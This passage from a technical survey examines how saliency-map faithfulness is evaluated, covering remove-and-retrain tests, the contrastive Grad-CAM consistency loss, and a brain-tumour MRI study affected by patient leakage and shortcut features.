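This happens because a black pixel erases part of a stroke, while an average pixel is dark grey and leaves a faint stroke behind. On the background, an average pixel also adds a kind of mark that was absent from the training images. Ismail and colleagues treat the black curve as the correct one and conclude that removal tests may be unreliable on data without a known uninformative value, such as most photographs. Even black isn't entirely neutral, because blacking out the left side of an 8 leaves something like a 3.

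### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to solve the problem by making the replacement familiar. Their test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the most salient 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
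3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images, five for each setting.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The further it falls, the better the map.

A comparison on ImageNet strongly supports retraining. An ordinary ResNet-50 was 76.68% accurate. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels cut its accuracy to 0.5%, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information.

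Input gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients all did worse than a random ranking under ROAR, both on ImageNet and on two other sets of photographs. The only methods that clearly beat a random ranking combine the maps of many noisy copies of an image in certain ways, such as by averaging their squares.

That result damages the case for the basic maps, but part of it may come from the test. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed more scattered pixels. A network can often predict a scattered missing pixel from its neighbours, so a map can score well partly because the pixels it marks are clumped together. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in ROAR related to how blurry a map is. Class information may also leak to the retrained network through the mask again, because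 the replaced pixels can form a silhouette of the object, which random removal does not leave.

ROAR can also give a faithful map a poor score when image features are redundant. If a network recognizes dogs by their faces, a map that highlights the face is faithful. But a network retrained on images without the faces can learn to use the tails instead, so its accuracy may hardly fall. ROAR measures how much information about the class is lost from the dataset when the highlighted pixels are removed, whereas evaluating a classifier trained with a map loss requires measuring what that particular network uses.

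### A loss that rewards consistency

A network's map should follow the object if someone flips or crops the picture. Pillai, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*, turned this into a training objective called Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC). It needs no annotated regions. Let $g(x)$ be the Grad-CAM map of image $x$ for the network's top class, and let $T_i$ be a random crop, flip or change of scale. There are two ways to get a map of the altered image: compute the map first and alter it, or alter the image first and compute the map. The loss rewards agreement between the two:

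$$L_i = -\log\frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\, g(T_i(x_i)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp\big(\text{sim}(T_i(g(x_i)),\, g(T_j(x_j)))/\tau\big)}.$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity of two maps, and $\tau = 0.5$. The sum in the denominator runs over all images in the batch, so the loss is also lower when an image's map differs from those of other images. Training adds $\lambda L_i$ to the usual cross-entropy.

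Suppose there are three images, the two versions of one image's map have a similarity of 0.9, and the similarities to the other images' maps are 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is then 0.44. If the network gave every image the same blob in the middle, all three similarities might be 0.9, and the loss would be $\ln 3 = 1.10$. The comparison with other images thus penalizes a map that is consistent only because it never changes. However, the loss doesn't require the map to highlight the object, and a map that highlighted the grass in each crop would have an equally low loss.

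On ImageNet, the share of a ResNet-50's saliency that fell inside the annotated boxes rose from 54.77% to 71.75%, while accuracy fell from 76.13% to 74.60%. The insertion score improved from 0.486 to 0.522. Pillai and colleagues also measured consistency using the CGC loss on held-out images in batches of 32, and it fell from 3.15 to 2.64. The loss would be 3.47 if all the maps in a batch were equally similar and 1.65 at best, so the maps became more consistent but were still far from perfectly consistent.

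Without the comparison with other images, accuracy was 74.80%, practically the same as with the full loss, but only 39.84% of the saliency fell inside the boxes. Training can greatly change a network's maps with almost no change in accuracy, so meeting the map objective doesn't prove that the network makes its decisions differently.

Pillai and colleagues also tested the same ResNet-50s with contrastive top-down attention, a saliency method that played no part in the training. The share of saliency inside the boxes rose from 74.78% to 75.50%, a gain of 0.7 points compared with 17 for Grad-CAM. The small gain is another reason for caution, though they present it as evidence that the improvement carries over. Either contrastive top-down attention had little room to improve, or CGC mostly changed the Grad-CAM map.

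CGC raised accuracy on four datasets of closely related classes, by 2.1 points for aircraft models, 1.4 for bird species, 0.6 for car models and 0.1 for flowers. With only five or ten training photographs per class, the gains were larger for birds and cars but smaller for aircraft. With five photographs of each bird species, accuracy rose from 51.7% to 55.2%, averaged over 20 random draws of the training images. Pillai and colleagues attribute this to regularization, and the results for cars support this explanation. With five photographs per car model, accuracy rose from 34.3% to 36.9% while the share of saliency inside the boxes fell from 64.08% to 62.13%. Although the researchers suspect that maps from such inaccurate networks are noisy, better-placed saliency can't easily explain this gain.

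### Better-placed maps of brain tumours

Akter and colleagues applied CGC to brain scans and found better localization without a clear gain in faithfulness. They trained a ResNet-50 for 20 epochs with and without the CGC loss ($\lambda = 0.25$). They split the data into five folds and kept all of each patient's images in the same fold.

The grouping matters because the dataset has about 13 slices per patient. In *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, Li and Oluwadare (2026) trained four kinds of network on the same dataset, once with each patient's slices kept in a single fold and once with them mixed across folds. Mixing raised balanced accuracy, the average recall over the three tumour types, by 3.2 to 4.6 points. The CGC network and the ordinary one differed in accuracy by less than half as much (1.24 points, or about 38 slices), a difference Akter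 and colleagues declined to call an improvement.

They argue that an evaluation should keep three properties apart: consistency under transformations, localization, and faithfulness. Their results (means and standard deviations over the folds) are easier to interpret when sorted that way:

| Property | Measure | Ordinary training | With CGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | None (flipped examples only) | – | – |
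| Localization | Pointing game (higher is better) | 27.24 ± 3.76% | 36.02 ± 4.00% |
| Localization | Relevance mass accuracy (higher is better) | 11.17 ± 1.60% | 18.01 ± 2.70% |
| Faithfulness | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| Faithfulness | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 |
| Faithfulness | IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 |

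IROF (iterative removal of features) divides the image into regions, 70 in this case, and removes them in order of average saliency. A faster drop in probability gives a better score.

Akter and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure consistency, the property that CGC trains for. Localization improved for all three tumour types. Of the insertion and deletion scores, one improved and the other worsened, but both changes are smaller than the variation between folds, so the disagreement may be partly noise.

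The scores for each tumour type suggest another explanation. For meningiomas, the ordinary network's insertion score was 0.96, so its probability for that class must have been close to 1 along almost the whole curve, even with few pixels restored. With CGC, the meningioma insertion score fell to 0.90 and the deletion score from 0.69 to 0.41. For gliomas, insertion rose from 0.81 to 0.92. Given the number of images of each type, the deletion score for gliomas and pituitary tumours together must have risen by about 0.15. Both scores therefore fell for meningiomas and apparently rose for gliomas. The same pattern would appear if the ordinary network tended to classify a nearly empty scan as a meningioma and the CGC network did so less often, as in the example of the two networks with the same map. Scoring a random map on each network would help separate this effect from the quality of the maps,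 but the results don't include that test.

Pituitary tumours had the best deletion and IROF scores with ordinary training (0.07 and 0.91), although their maps were the worst placed. The maps may have correctly highlighted anatomy outside the tumour that the network relied on, or the network may have stopped predicting a pituitary tumour as soon as any part of the image was removed.

A classifier trained on these data could well rely on anatomy other than the tumour. Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, achieved high accuracy without any information about the tumour. They attribute this to how radiologists chose the slices. A scan produces many slices, and a radiologist who wants to show a particular tumour picks one from the part of the head that contains it, so the visible anatomy can indicate the tumour type.

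Li and Oluwadare tested 44 of their trained networks with parts of the images hidden. Balanced accuracy was about 0.80 to 0.93 when only the tumour was hidden, and 0.36 to 0.48 when only the tumour was visible. Guessing would score 0.33. However, the networks had never trained on masked images, and a tumour on a blank background looks less like a scan than a scan with a hole in it does. The hole also shows where the tumour was. The gap therefore probably overstates how much more the networks rely on the rest of the image than on the tumour, though the high scores without the tumour agree with Wallis and Buvat's finding.

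The training recipe may have encouraged the shortcut further. Akter and colleagues randomly cropped the training images to as little as 8% of their area. Some crops must have missed the tumour but kept its label, which rewards a network for recognizing the tumour type from the surrounding anatomy. A map could therefore be more consistent and still highlight that anatomy instead of the tumour. In the chest X-rays of Viviano and colleagues, overlap with the marked region was only weakly linked to AUC, which is a similar reason not to infer one property from another.

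### Removing features the way training did

Many of these difficulties come from showing a network inputs unlike those it trained on. Hooker and colleagues observe that a replacement value is uninformative only if the network has learned to treat it that way, and Ismail and colleagues argue that a network should train on the mask used in the test. The best defense of trained maps is that, if training includes the intervention, a researcher can apply it to the finished network and compare the network's response with the map. Ordinary training doesn't allow this check, so a post-hoc map of an ordinary network is harder to verify, even if it is correct.

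Training can make a removal test valid only if the test closely matches the training. Saliency guided training replaces low-gradient pixels with random values, whereas the MNIST test that showed its advantage replaced high-gradient pixels with black. Black pixels are common in MNIST images, but the network hadn't been trained on images missing their most important pixels. CGC trains on flipped and cropped images, so it doesn't prepare a network for missing patches at all. Masked fine-tuning comes closer because it hides anything from none to all of the words, which makes the removal tests on RoBERTa valid.

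A test can also match the training too closely. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) trains classifiers on versions of the insertion and deletion scores. Higher scores on new images would show that the training worked, but they would not independently show that the maps describe the classifier better, because the network could improve them by changing how it responds to images with pixels removed. A separate predictor trained on random masks, as in EVAL-X, avoids some of this circularity, but it measures how much information the selected features contain, not how the original classifier uses them.

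The advantage also comes more from the masking than from the map, since RoBERTa's post-hoc maps can be tested just as well. For the brain scans, a fairer comparison would be to train both networks on partly masked images, one with CGC and one without, and score each network's maps against random maps for the same network. If CGC still scored higher over several seeds, that would be good evidence that its maps describe the classifier better, in addition to fitting the tumour outlines.
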